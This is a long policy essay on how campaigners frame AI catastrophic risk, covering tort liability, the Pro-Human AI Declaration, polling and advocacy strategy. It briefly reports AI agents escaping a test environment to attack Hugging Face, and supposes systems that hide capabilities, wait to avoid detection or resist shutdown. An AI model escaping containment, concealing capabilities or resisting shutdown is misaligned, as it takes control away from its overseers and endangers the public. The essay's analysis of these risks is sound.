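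In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggests that when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been far worse, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition in these cases. The developer would then pay for the risk in instalments, before a catastrophe that could destroy the company or leave nobody to collect.

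Suppose that each year a company has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss that does $5 million in damage. To make the company bear the full expected harm, a court would have to charge it about $10 billion for each near miss. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that, and would try hard to avoid it.

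The Hugging Face attack looks like the sort of case Weil has in mind, but current law treats it very differently. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are capped at $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would total $200,000. Judges can reach a much larger total by counting in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled, but it still would not depend on how much worse the attack could have been.

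One of several objections to Weil's proposal is that the most dangerous companies would still be judgment-proof. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the charge for each near miss would be about $10 trillion, ten times what the company is worth.

Such awards also face a constitutional obstacle. A punitive award of $10 billion on top of $5 million in damages is a ratio of 2,000 to one, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio would be lawful. Weil's supporters can cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But the potential harm in that case was in the millions of dollars, and a lawyer could estimate it. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred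 or more, and awards based on them would differ by as much.

Heavy charges would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near misses. The California Attorney General already accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about its incidents, when far less money was at stake. Weil's scheme would therefore need mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection, which are duties that apply before any harm occurs. The scheme would also collect nothing if the first serious failure were the catastrophe itself, which could happen if an AI system were capable of waiting until it could succeed and so produced no near miss.

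### Decisions that bind everyone

Campaigners who look to voters instead of courts base their argument on consent. They argue that AI will affect nearly everybody, but a few companies and their investors decide how fast it develops and have an outsized say in the rules, and the people affected never agreed to this. In their view, a decision that binds everyone needs everyone's consent, so the public should decide through elections and legislatures what companies may build.

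This argument applies even to a developer who has injured nobody, because it holds that imposing the risk without asking is wrong in itself. People who think extinction is far-fetched can accept it too. Supporters think it could succeed because lobbying works best while a policy is technical and few people are watching, and less well once politicians expect to lose votes. In their view, the public would make the issue impossible to ignore, and specialists would draft the rules.

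Supporters can cite the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, as evidence that anger about one child can lead to general duties for an industry. In 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and the case became a central argument for the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers far more than posts about self-harm. But the other harms it addressed came from the same websites, and an untested model on a laboratory's own servers is much further from a parent's concerns.

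Taken literally, a requirement for everyone's consent would let any one person veto a technology. In practice it has to mean the consent of a majority of voters in one country, and they might vote for the AI race if somebody promised them new medicines or victory over China. The companies would then have the voters' consent, but catastrophic risk would be the same. Mathias Habib's father, who lives in Lebanon, can sue OpenAI in San Francisco but cannot vote there, although a catastrophe that began in California would also reach Lebanon.

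### Whether extinction talk protects companies

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, wants the debate to centre on accountability instead of superintelligence. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that extinction is a convenient subject for companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. If AI stays controllable, the profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can look responsible by funding safety research and avoid questions about discrimination or the environment.

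They also object to the arithmetic behind some extinction warnings. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the generations that would never live gives an expected loss greater than any injustice being done to people today. They conclude that anyone who reasons this way cannot weigh present harms fairly.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) that AI executives fight regulation by advertising future dangers, whereas tobacco companies fought it by asking for more research. Some executives signed the March 2023 call for a pause, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the industry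 had designed.

This is decent evidence that companies are comfortable with talk of extinction as long as the remedy is voluntary. It is weaker evidence of a strategy, and Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely saw an opportunity than met in secret to plan one. The diversion also worked less well than the title suggests. While negotiating the AI Act, which passed in 2024, European lawmakers added binding duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including a duty to assess systemic risks.

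The best reply to AlgorithmWatch rests on those duties. If a law requires frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models) to test their systems, report incidents and admit independent auditors, executives gain nothing by talking about extinction, because each warning becomes an argument for enforcing the law. The nonprofits' lawsuit uses the executives' words against them in much this way. Auditors with access to a model could also check it for manipulation or bias. Loi and colleagues' position is compatible with this reply, since they take long-term risks seriously and want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". They even connect the two concerns, suggesting that violations of rights erode democracy and that a weakened democracy cannot organise against an existential threat.

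Binding duties serve both concerns only if the law explicitly covers both. A test of whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon won't reveal that an employer's screening software is biased, and that software may not come from a frontier lab. AlgorithmWatch's tool, which assesses effects on fundamental rights, would probably not catch a model that was hiding its capabilities. The two sides could share a regulator, reporting rules and rights of inspection, but they would still compete for inspectors' time.

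### Harm with no company to sue

Holding companies accountable would not be enough if a government built the dangerous system itself. Courts mostly cannot hear claims against a foreign state for its official acts, and people can sue the US government only where it has consented. Voters may be able to restrain their own government, but not a rival's. Treaties can deal with systems that governments build, but a frame that blames companies gives people no particular reason to ask for a treaty.

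Courts may struggle to hold anyone liable for harm done with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, alter and run. If a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model in an attack, the stranger may be untraceable or penniless, while the developer may be in another country and will say that somebody else altered the product. The developer cannot recall the model because copies are already on other people's machines. Duties that apply before any harm occurs still make sense, since publication is the last point at which anyone can stop the model from spreading.

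Some harms involve no lawbreaking. A company that replaces its workers to keep up with competitors breaks no law, so nobody could sue over the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What the lawsuits would leave undone

Of the four tests, the accountability frame does best on giving other groups their own reason to join. Parents, consumer groups and attorneys general joined before anyone asked them to worry about extinction. Because these groups have their own reasons, the frame includes catastrophic risk only when someone adds it. Even the nonprofits' complaint names extinction, but the headline they chose for Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) is about bioweapons and cyberattacks.

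Liability restrains a developer with no record of harm only through fear of a future lawsuit. Testing and approval requirements would bind the developer from the start, if they cover unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, so a law that required testing only for finished products would not have covered those models.

Governments and companies could meet most of the current demands and leave catastrophic risk nearly unchanged. OpenAI could pay the families, check its users' ages, stop exaggerating its products' safety and build California a better-guarded test environment, and then still train a system that nobody could control. Lawsuits are especially easy to resolve without reducing that risk because plaintiffs can settle them, as Garcia was entitled to do, and a private settlement need not include anything that benefits the public. To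 reduce the risk, campaigners would have to ask for a regulator that could refuse permission for a training run, or pair liability with a ban on superintelligence, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration does.

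## Being pro-human and opposing the race to replace people

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for criminal liability for executives and a ban on superintelligence. It also calls for rules on monopolies, personal data, labels for AI-generated content, legal personhood for machines, and chatbots that befriend children. These demands are meant to be united by one complaint, that AI companies are racing to replace people when they could be building tools for them.

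### A secret meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute organised the drafting. On January 26–28, 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel at the invitation of Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, published by The Verge, that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, people who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and prominent supporters of Donald Trump.

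The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its futures programme, told Nguyen this was deliberate, because she had seen companies dominate other conferences through their size and money. In 2017, by contrast, the institute had brought more than 100 technology leaders to a conference at Asilomar. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who by 2026 were running companies the institute wanted to restrain, all backed the 23 principles that came out of it.

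The participants in New Orleans agreed quickly, and even the least popular position won 94% approval. That is impressive given how much else they disagree about, but less so given that Tegmark had picked them. Smaller groups had already worked on the text at several workshops (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*), so the meeting mostly ratified it. The organisers' page with the draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, but also about a dozen of the institute's own staff and many others from AI safety groups. Neither the Civil Liberties Union nor Heritage is on the list of endorsing organisations the institute published with its poll.

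The institute released the Declaration on March 4. Early endorsers included Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed. The Declaration's site now lists 908 people and 313 organisations. Some of the organisations are tiny, including a travel agency, and several appear twice, so the few with large memberships matter far more than the total.

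The teachers' union had a practical reason to join. Its president, Randi Weingarten, told Nguyen that she found the institute's views remarkably close to the union's own rules for AI in schools. On its own, the union could perhaps have pushed lawmakers on child safety, but it would make them nervous if it arrived with other unions, churches and some allies from the opposing party.

Signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* committed nobody to very much. In the PDF version, only the Future of Life Institute puts its name to the preamble, and the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body linked to the largest American union federation, attached a statement affirming the five headings and listing eight policies it wants, including stronger bargaining rights, protection for intellectual property and a say for workers in AI research. None of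 the eight concerns superintelligence. Project Liberty Institute, which works on people's control over their data, signed with the reservation that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has since signed too, although Microsoft intends to develop superintelligence and the Declaration would prohibit anyone from doing so for now. He may expect scientists to agree on a safe method before Microsoft builds superintelligence, or he may support only the Declaration's general aim. The organisers had excluded the industry, but they accepted his signature.

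### Replacement as the diagnosis

According to the preamble, people are losing their place first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and positions of authority, and an "influential fringe" even wants to alter or replace humanity itself. These are very different losses, and the case for the frame depends on showing that one process threatens to cause them all.

In an account of the New Orleans meeting, Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum reports that Aguirre opened it by trying to do this. He told the participants that many companies no longer treat AI as an aid to people's work and increasingly present it as a substitute for human labour, not just as a tool for attention, connection or even intimacy. He called the race to general AI a race to replace human work, and the race to superintelligence a race for power. The Future of Life Institute's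 notes to a later podcast list the races as attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence.

These might be stages of one process, because at each stage a company can plausibly earn more by removing the person. A company that sells a bookkeeper a better tool can charge for some of the hours it saves, while one that sells a substitute for the bookkeeper can charge almost as much as the bookkeeper earns. A similar incentive applies to chatbots that compete with friends for a teenager's evening and to agents that no longer wait for a manager to approve their decisions. If this continues long enough, the result is roughly the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions that no longer need people stop serving them.

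This lets each group oppose the kind of replacement that concerns it. An actor can think of a synthetic performer, a pastor of a lonely parishioner who confides in a machine, and a union organiser of a closed office. The groups can also explain the problem in incompatible ways. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Hardin that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. A progressive who thinks the companies just want to cut their wage bills can sign the same statement.

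The link to catastrophe is weaker. Suppose a man with a grudge asks an AI model how to make a virus more contagious, and it tells him. The model has replaced nobody. It has done what he asked, as a controllable tool should, and has amplified his potential, as the preamble says AI should do for people. One clause says that AI must not be designed to control weapons of mass destruction, but this man controls the weapon himself. The Declaration's signatories could answer that developers would be liable for poor safeguards, or that a regulator could stretch the clause on testing chatbots, which mentions suicidal thoughts and "other known harms", to cover this case. Neither answer concerns replacement. The OpenAI agents that got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not take anyone's job either.

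Examples of replacement without catastrophe are even easier to find. Lifts used to have operators, and now passengers press the button. A publisher may replace its translators with AI, or a widower may come to prefer a chatbot to his neighbours. People have good reasons to object to some of these changes, but all of them could happen while humans could still switch off every machine involved.

The sentence about the fringe is also a problem because it suggests that the danger to humanity comes from people who want humanity replaced. The PDF ends with a link to *The Merge*, a blog post by Sam Altman about humans and machines merging, apparently to support that sentence. Some people in the industry do hold such views, but ControlAI's argument about losing control doesn't depend on those views, since a laboratory whose staff all wanted humanity to flourish could still build something it couldn't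 stop.

Opponents of regulation can also call their position pro-human. In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future argues that the most pro-human societies were those that adopted new tools and governed them wisely, and gives the printing press, electrification and antibiotics as examples. The Declaration's supporters could accept most of this. Their preamble promises unprecedented health and prosperity from AI tools, and Tegmark told AFP, for *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), that AI offers "incredible opportunities". But they need a way to distinguish a tool from a replacement, which is difficult because software that lets one accountant do the work of five is a tool for that accountant but replaces the other four.

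Aguirre's earlier proposal avoids the problem. It would close the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and an inspector could apply those criteria without asking whether anyone had lost a job. So the most useful remedy proposed doesn't really follow from the complaint about replacement, although that complaint attracts the supporters.

### Which of the 33 clauses address catastrophic risk

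The Declaration has 33 principles under five headings. AFP counted 34, probably because the New Orleans draft listed the clause on honesty about capabilities twice.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the preamble or the principles. The preamble lists risks to national security, prosperity, privacy, democracy, childhood and faith, among others, but not the risk that everyone dies. "Catastrophic" appears once, in a clause about punishing executives. The omission is surprising for an institute whose stated mission is to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", and it must have made signing easier for people who find talk of extinction far-fetched. Ekō is more explicit in its petition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, where it says that AI should not "wipe us out".

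Vocabulary is a poor guide to what the clauses would do, though. A better rule is to count a clause as addressing catastrophic risk directly if a laboratory could break it just by building or running a dangerous system, before that system had hurt anyone. A clause addresses the risk indirectly if it would help outsiders enforce such a limit, deter a careless company, or protect people from a gradual loss of influence. Applied to the whole list, the rule gives this result:

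| Heading | Clauses | Direct | Indirect | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 5 | 12 | 16 |

Another reader might move two or three clauses between the last columns, but the direct clauses are fairly clear, and they are all under the first heading.

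The most important of them would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists reach a broad consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". This puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to persuade both scientists and the public before building it. The clause goes further than its title, "No Superintelligence Race", because it would also bind a company with no competitors. The signatories leave open who would measure the consensus, and whether scientists employed by the laboratories would count towards it. The clause is weaker than the permanent ban in the Sanders bill, but that may help a coalition, because nobody has to believe that superintelligence could never be safe.

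A second clause, "No Reckless Architectures", doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence. It rules out systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If lawmakers took it literally, it might affect work already under way. Aguirre remarked in New Orleans that Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve its own code. But the word "designed" leaves a large gap, because ControlAI fears a system that resists shutdown although its developers never intended it to, and those developers could truthfully say they hadn't designed it that way.

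The off-switch clause has no such gap, because it requires powerful systems to have a mechanism that lets their operators shut them down promptly, whatever anyone intended. Another clause requires that people have the authority and capacity to understand and override AI systems. Developers still cannot explain much of what happens inside their large models, so a strict reading of "understand" would rule out most of these models. A court would probably choose a looser reading.

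The last of the five would require highly autonomous systems to pass an independent review before anyone develops them. The requirement applies where controllability is "not obvious". A company would presumably argue that its system was obviously controllable, so someone outside the company would have to decide when a review is needed.

The clause that comes closest to describing a catastrophe is in the group about concentrated power. AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which extinction would do. This clause counts as indirect because it gives a laboratory no guidance on what to do differently, and nobody could show that the laboratory had broken it until the damage was permanent. The clause that would make executives criminally responsible for systems "causing catastrophic harm" is also indirect because, like other penalties of its kind, it would apply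 only after the harm was done.

The seven clauses on the human experience cover topics such as family bonds, children's development, addictive design and chatbots presented as human. None of them addresses catastrophic risk. Most seem sensible, and they are probably the main reason many signatories signed.

### Quarrels that come with the list

A long list also brings in disputes that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Under one clause, AI systems must not receive legal personhood, and nobody should design them so that they deserve it. The first part has some protective value, because an AI would find it harder to accumulate wealth in its own right if it could not own property or make contracts. The second part implies that a machine could deserve personhood. If a laboratory broke the rule and built such a machine, the law would deny personhood to a being that, by the signatories'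 own account, deserved it. Even someone terrified of superintelligence could think that was wrong.

Participants in New Orleans seem to have started instead from what makes someone a person. In Richardson's account, they located personhood in vulnerability, interdependence and relationships of love, which AI cannot replicate, and they worried about chatbots gaining speech protections. For a religious signatory, personhood may be close to the central issue. It was also topical. Nguyen notes that Anthropic had recently raised the possibility that its AI had become conscious.

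The clause against monopolies could make a catastrophe more likely. If a government split one leading laboratory into three, three companies would be racing instead of one. This matters less while the ban on superintelligence is in force, since none of the three could legally build it. But then the safety of the antitrust clause depends on keeping the ban, and different people care about each clause.

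Protecting children can conflict with protecting privacy, because a company has to find out who is a child before it can treat children differently. Spitfire News reports that opponents of a Florida bill on companion chatbots include people who object to age-verification software and digital IDs. Both sides of that argument could find support in the Declaration. Elsewhere the Declaration avoids a fight by leaving out the means. For instance, it says AI's benefits "should be shared broadly" but doesn't specify whether through taxes, wages or cheaper goods, and the left and right wings of the coalition would probably disagree about that.

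### What the poll can and cannot show

The institute commissioned a poll from Tavern Research before it released the text. Javorsky told Nguyen that activists in a room may think they are representative, and that "you have to actually validate those with real people". Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives the results from 1,004 likely US voters surveyed online on February 19 and 20, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. The pollsters gave less weight to people who did badly on attention checks, some of which asked about made-up politicians.

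In the main question, voters chose between two visions. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, progress is fast, government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets determine what works. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%. Among those who voted in the 2024 presidential election, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose it.

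A bundled question like this cannot show which part persuaded people. Suppose 35% of voters care only about protecting children, 25% only about making companies pay for harm, and 20% only about privacy, and none of them has ever thought about human control. They would all choose the first vision, giving it 80%. The result would be the same if all 80% cared only about human control. To tell these cases apart, a pollster would have to show different groups of voters different versions, each missing one element. The second vision is also quite extreme, so someone who wanted only light regulation might have chosen the first to avoid it.

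The institute does not always respect this limit. Voters chose a package of at least six things, but the Declaration's site puts the 80% under the heading that Americans chose "human control over speed by 8 to 1". Nguyen likewise reported it as the result for the best-performing principle.

Separate questions are more informative. 77% of voters preferred keeping AI under human control, while 11% preferred giving it more independence. Similarly, 72% preferred making AI builders legally responsible for harms, while 15% preferred a lighter system aimed at negligence and fraud. Voters also favored preventing monopolies, by 69% to 16%. The slogan about human control is therefore roughly right, but the evidence for it comes from a different question.

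In a separate question on the superintelligence clause, 69% agreed with the prohibition and 9% disagreed. This is the best evidence in the poll that voters would accept a remedy for catastrophic risk. Another 22% took neither side, compared with 12% on human control, possibly because many people had no settled idea of what superintelligence is. The wording probably also raised support, because the ban would last until scientists agree that the technology is safe, and few people want unsafe technology. The question did not mention anything voters might have to give up in the meantime, such as new medicines or a lead over China. The write-up gives figures by party only for the bundle, so the 73% of Trump voters who backed the bundle cannot be counted as supporters of this ban.

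### What grew out of the Declaration

The institute had already started an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which Hardin says would spend up to $8 million. Five days after the release, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* describes this as the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation. Both projects deal with companion chatbots. Later in the year the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

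In September, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a more permanent body, an alliance of more than 50 organisations in technology, policy, research, investment and philanthropy. Its five co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, had signed the Declaration as president of Project Liberty Institute. Both projects use the term "pro-human" and involve several of the same people, but their aims differ. The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and it objects that a handful of corporations are deciding how AI works, who owns people's memories and data, and who captures the value.

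It plans to coordinate policy, test campaign messages, work with countries other than the United States and China, create demand for better products, and design a "pro-human AI stack", an architecture for safe, open and fair AI systems. It does not mention superintelligence in describing any of these five lines of work. The policy work could include a ban, and Aguirre presumably hopes it will, but a coalition could complete the other four without changing the frontier labs' plans. The stack may even cause conflict. If "open" means publishing model weights, people who fear catastrophe would object, since nobody can recall a published model.

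Humans First, another signatory, is trying to build a popular movement. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the group's director of conservative coalitions is Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump, and that one of its senior fellows is Joe Allen, who used to cover technology for Bannon's *War Room* podcast. The group's meeting at a Manhattan church drew engineers from AI companies who worried about human creativity, and neighbours who wondered whether data centres would raise their electricity bills. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then one of the White House's leading figures on AI, attacked the group online as "a censorship power play". Spitfire News reports that the organisers stressed at the meeting that they were nonpartisan, while Trump supporters were prominent on the group's social media. Kremer also led a delegation to the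 speaker of the Florida House to demand a vote on the chatbot bill.

Allen doubts that anyone can manufacture such a movement. He told Nguyen that money, media and social engineering would not create one, and that a statement could at most inspire people. In NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, he described the signatories as ranging from "reasonable techno-optimists" to a few "quasi-Luddites", including himself.

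Critics have asked whether people so far apart agree on anything important. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) quotes Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, as saying that Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders are "fighting for the same thing", but notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy signed the Declaration, makes a sharper complaint in the same article. She says the money pouring into opposing AI camps has polarized the field, so policymakers see AI safety as something to embrace or resist when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

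Supporters have a reasonable answer to the first criticism. Javorsky kept hearing participants tell each other that they would not have the luxury of debating their other differences "if we don't get this thing right". On that view, the coalition needs only enough agreement to keep those debates possible. But "this thing" could mean superintelligence to one participant and chatbots in schools to another. At least one ally outside the safety field, who may not be typical, does seem to mean both. Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America, complained to Nguyen about psychological harm and the distribution of wealth, then added that AI executives no longer even blink at an existential threat to humanity.

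### Thirty-three demands in no order of priority

The Declaration gives other groups more reasons to join than the frames of human control or accountability do. A parent, a teacher, an actor and a pastor can each find a clause that addresses their concerns, and in some cases they helped write it. Its five direct clauses would also bind a developer who has harmed no customer. It only partly names the risk, since it refers to a loss of human control but not to mass death.

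If governments enforced all 33 clauses everywhere, catastrophic risk would fall a great deal. A rogue superintelligence would become much less likely because nobody could lawfully build one, although the man with the virus would still be a threat. The phrase "pro-human" by itself would do much less to reduce the risk, because Alliance for the Future can use it to argue for faster adoption of AI and the Pro-Human AI Coalition can use it to argue for better data rights. Stopping the "race to replace" is a little more specific, but a government could claim to have done it by protecting some jobs and restricting companion apps.

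No legislature is likely to adopt all 33 clauses at once, and the signatories have not ranked them. A state that wanted to look pro-human could begin with the seven on children, relationships and honest labelling, which are popular and relatively easy to adopt. Parents would have good reason to welcome these, but no laboratory would have to cancel a training run. The Future of Life Institute could refuse to support any package that left out the superintelligence clause, but it could not require its partners to do the same, because they agreed only with the spirit of the list.

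## The case against a single umbrella

Partners who agree only with the general aim of a list can drop any item on it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects a broad movement to drop catastrophic risk because it gives ordinary supporters too little to organise around. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, thinks campaigners don't need the other items because politicians will act on extinction risk if they hear about it in plain words. Both would do without an umbrella, but Leicht is far less confident that warning about extinction can succeed by itself.

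### Why a mass movement might drift

Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, two weeks before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence for general readers. He expected the book tour and the protests of the campaign group PauseAI to start a popular movement. Arguments about losing control of AI had never caught on as a political platform, so the organisers would have to recruit people who were mainly worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology in general.

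Such a movement would have trouble changing its demands because supporters commit to a particular one and tend to see a new one as a betrayal. A few specialists, by contrast, can switch to a better policy quickly. This flexibility matters because nobody yet knows which policies would reduce catastrophic risk most, and the answer changes with the technology. A campaign might once have asked governments to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate every model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Leicht thinks either demand would now be unworkable. A limit on training, for instance, restricts AI capabilities less once developers get more of a model's ability from the computing it does while answering.

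Supporters would also struggle to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and they can use that count to show their members why they are moving from seat belts to speed limits. No such count exists for extinction risk. Some apparent victories may be setbacks. For example, a laboratory that keeps its strongest model for internal use appears to be showing restraint, but outsiders can't examine the model.

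Leicht predicts that members would then fall back on causes they can see and understand, and that the movement would become an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Politicians would make this worse. A lobbyist backed by a movement tells a senator that voters will reward a particular vote. This works only if voters can recognise the law they wanted. If voters just want "AI regulation", the senator can earn the same reward with an easier law.

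Leicht's argument about demands has weakened. He wrote that the movement had no overarching goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, but it now has one in the bills from Bernie Sanders and Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. Campaigners could keep asking for the ban while officials revised the technical definitions it relies on. Progress would still be invisible, though. If a ban works, supporters will see no disaster and may conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

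Leicht also worries that organisers could discredit support that already exists. Earlier in 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which he attributes to public opposition that looked genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares little about their votes but infers that many more people feel the same way. If a foundation paid to recruit and place those people, their number reflects only the foundation's budget. Opponents could then dismiss all public concern as "astroturf" (fake grassroots support), including concern that nobody had paid for.

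Established safety organisations could suffer too. Vocal activists can help moderates in the same cause only while the public can tell the two apart, and Leicht doubts that the public could do so when both depend on the same funders.

### Separate organisations with narrow causes

Leicht prefers narrow organisations such as Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse images. Unions could play the same role on work, and artists on copyright. An organisation like Encode is hard to capture because its members joined for the cause it still pursues. If it embarrasses itself, the damage needn't spread to researchers working on loss of control. It can also lend those researchers political weight in the fights where their interests coincide.

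None of these groups would have to mention catastrophic risk, so it would be unlikely to get lost among their demands. Specialists would still handle it, and they could change their requests whenever the evidence required. But catastrophic risk would have no constituency of its own. When lawmakers cut a bill down in the last week of negotiations, an artists' group has good reason to defend the copyright section but none to hold out for a limit on superintelligence. Leicht is betting that expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation will be enough to protect that limit.

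### Saying extinction plainly

Before ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers, many policy experts warned it that extinction lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can discuss without seeming extreme. Some recommended raising current issues instead. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that the experts were wrong and that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or what it would take to prevent it.

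ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process and convincing them to take a position. Alfour divides the work into attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets politicians' attention with cold emails and informs them in person. It mostly skips persuasion, which Alfour calls "literally the easiest step", because lawmakers already care about staying alive. Finding an action that a single backbencher can take is harder.

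The "spectre" of his title is a habit he sees in the AI safety community of inventing clever alternatives to this plain approach. He says that each alternative can be defended, but that together they have left the public uninformed for a decade. He also argues that, even if the alternatives worked, people who believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy would be dishonest not to make that belief abundantly clear.

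ControlAI itself once took a less direct route by campaigning against deepfakes. In the comments under Alfour's essay, a critic called that campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge and defended the campaign's arguments about fraud and sexual images made without consent. Whoever is right, leaders of an umbrella should expect the same suspicion. If they campaign for children's safety while privately worrying most about extinction, parents may ask whether they would keep campaigning once the extinction problem was solved.

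Alfour's principle doesn't rule out joining an umbrella. ControlAI has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose principles never mention extinction, and that endorsement is consistent with Alfour's principle as long as ControlAI keeps using the word "extinction" elsewhere.

### What lawmakers have signed

In February 2026 Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 supported its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, puts the number of supporters at 125 by May 5. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work, starting with no contacts. The group has since repeated the method in Canada, where Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good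 at xrisk advocacy!*, describes personally briefing more than 135 lawmakers. Over 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support a similar campaign.

Signing the British statement requires less agreement than one might infer from these numbers. Its first sentence mentions extinction only to report that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk a global priority. The next praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The last asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign all of this, as could one who wants mandatory testing but would oppose a ban.

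Another sceptical commenter counted just 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 and looked up five at random. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres. A parliamentary motion about chatbots that pose as friends or therapists had drawn almost as many MPs, 33. Alfour replied that he was only trying to show that politicians will listen, and pointed to two debates in the House of Lords.

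Those debates do support him on that narrow point. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a peer warning colleagues that superintelligent machines "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out". Three weeks later, in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a speaker recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos well before scientists could test it. Nobody seems to have dismissed either speaker as a crank. But the Lords has limited power and debates many subjects.

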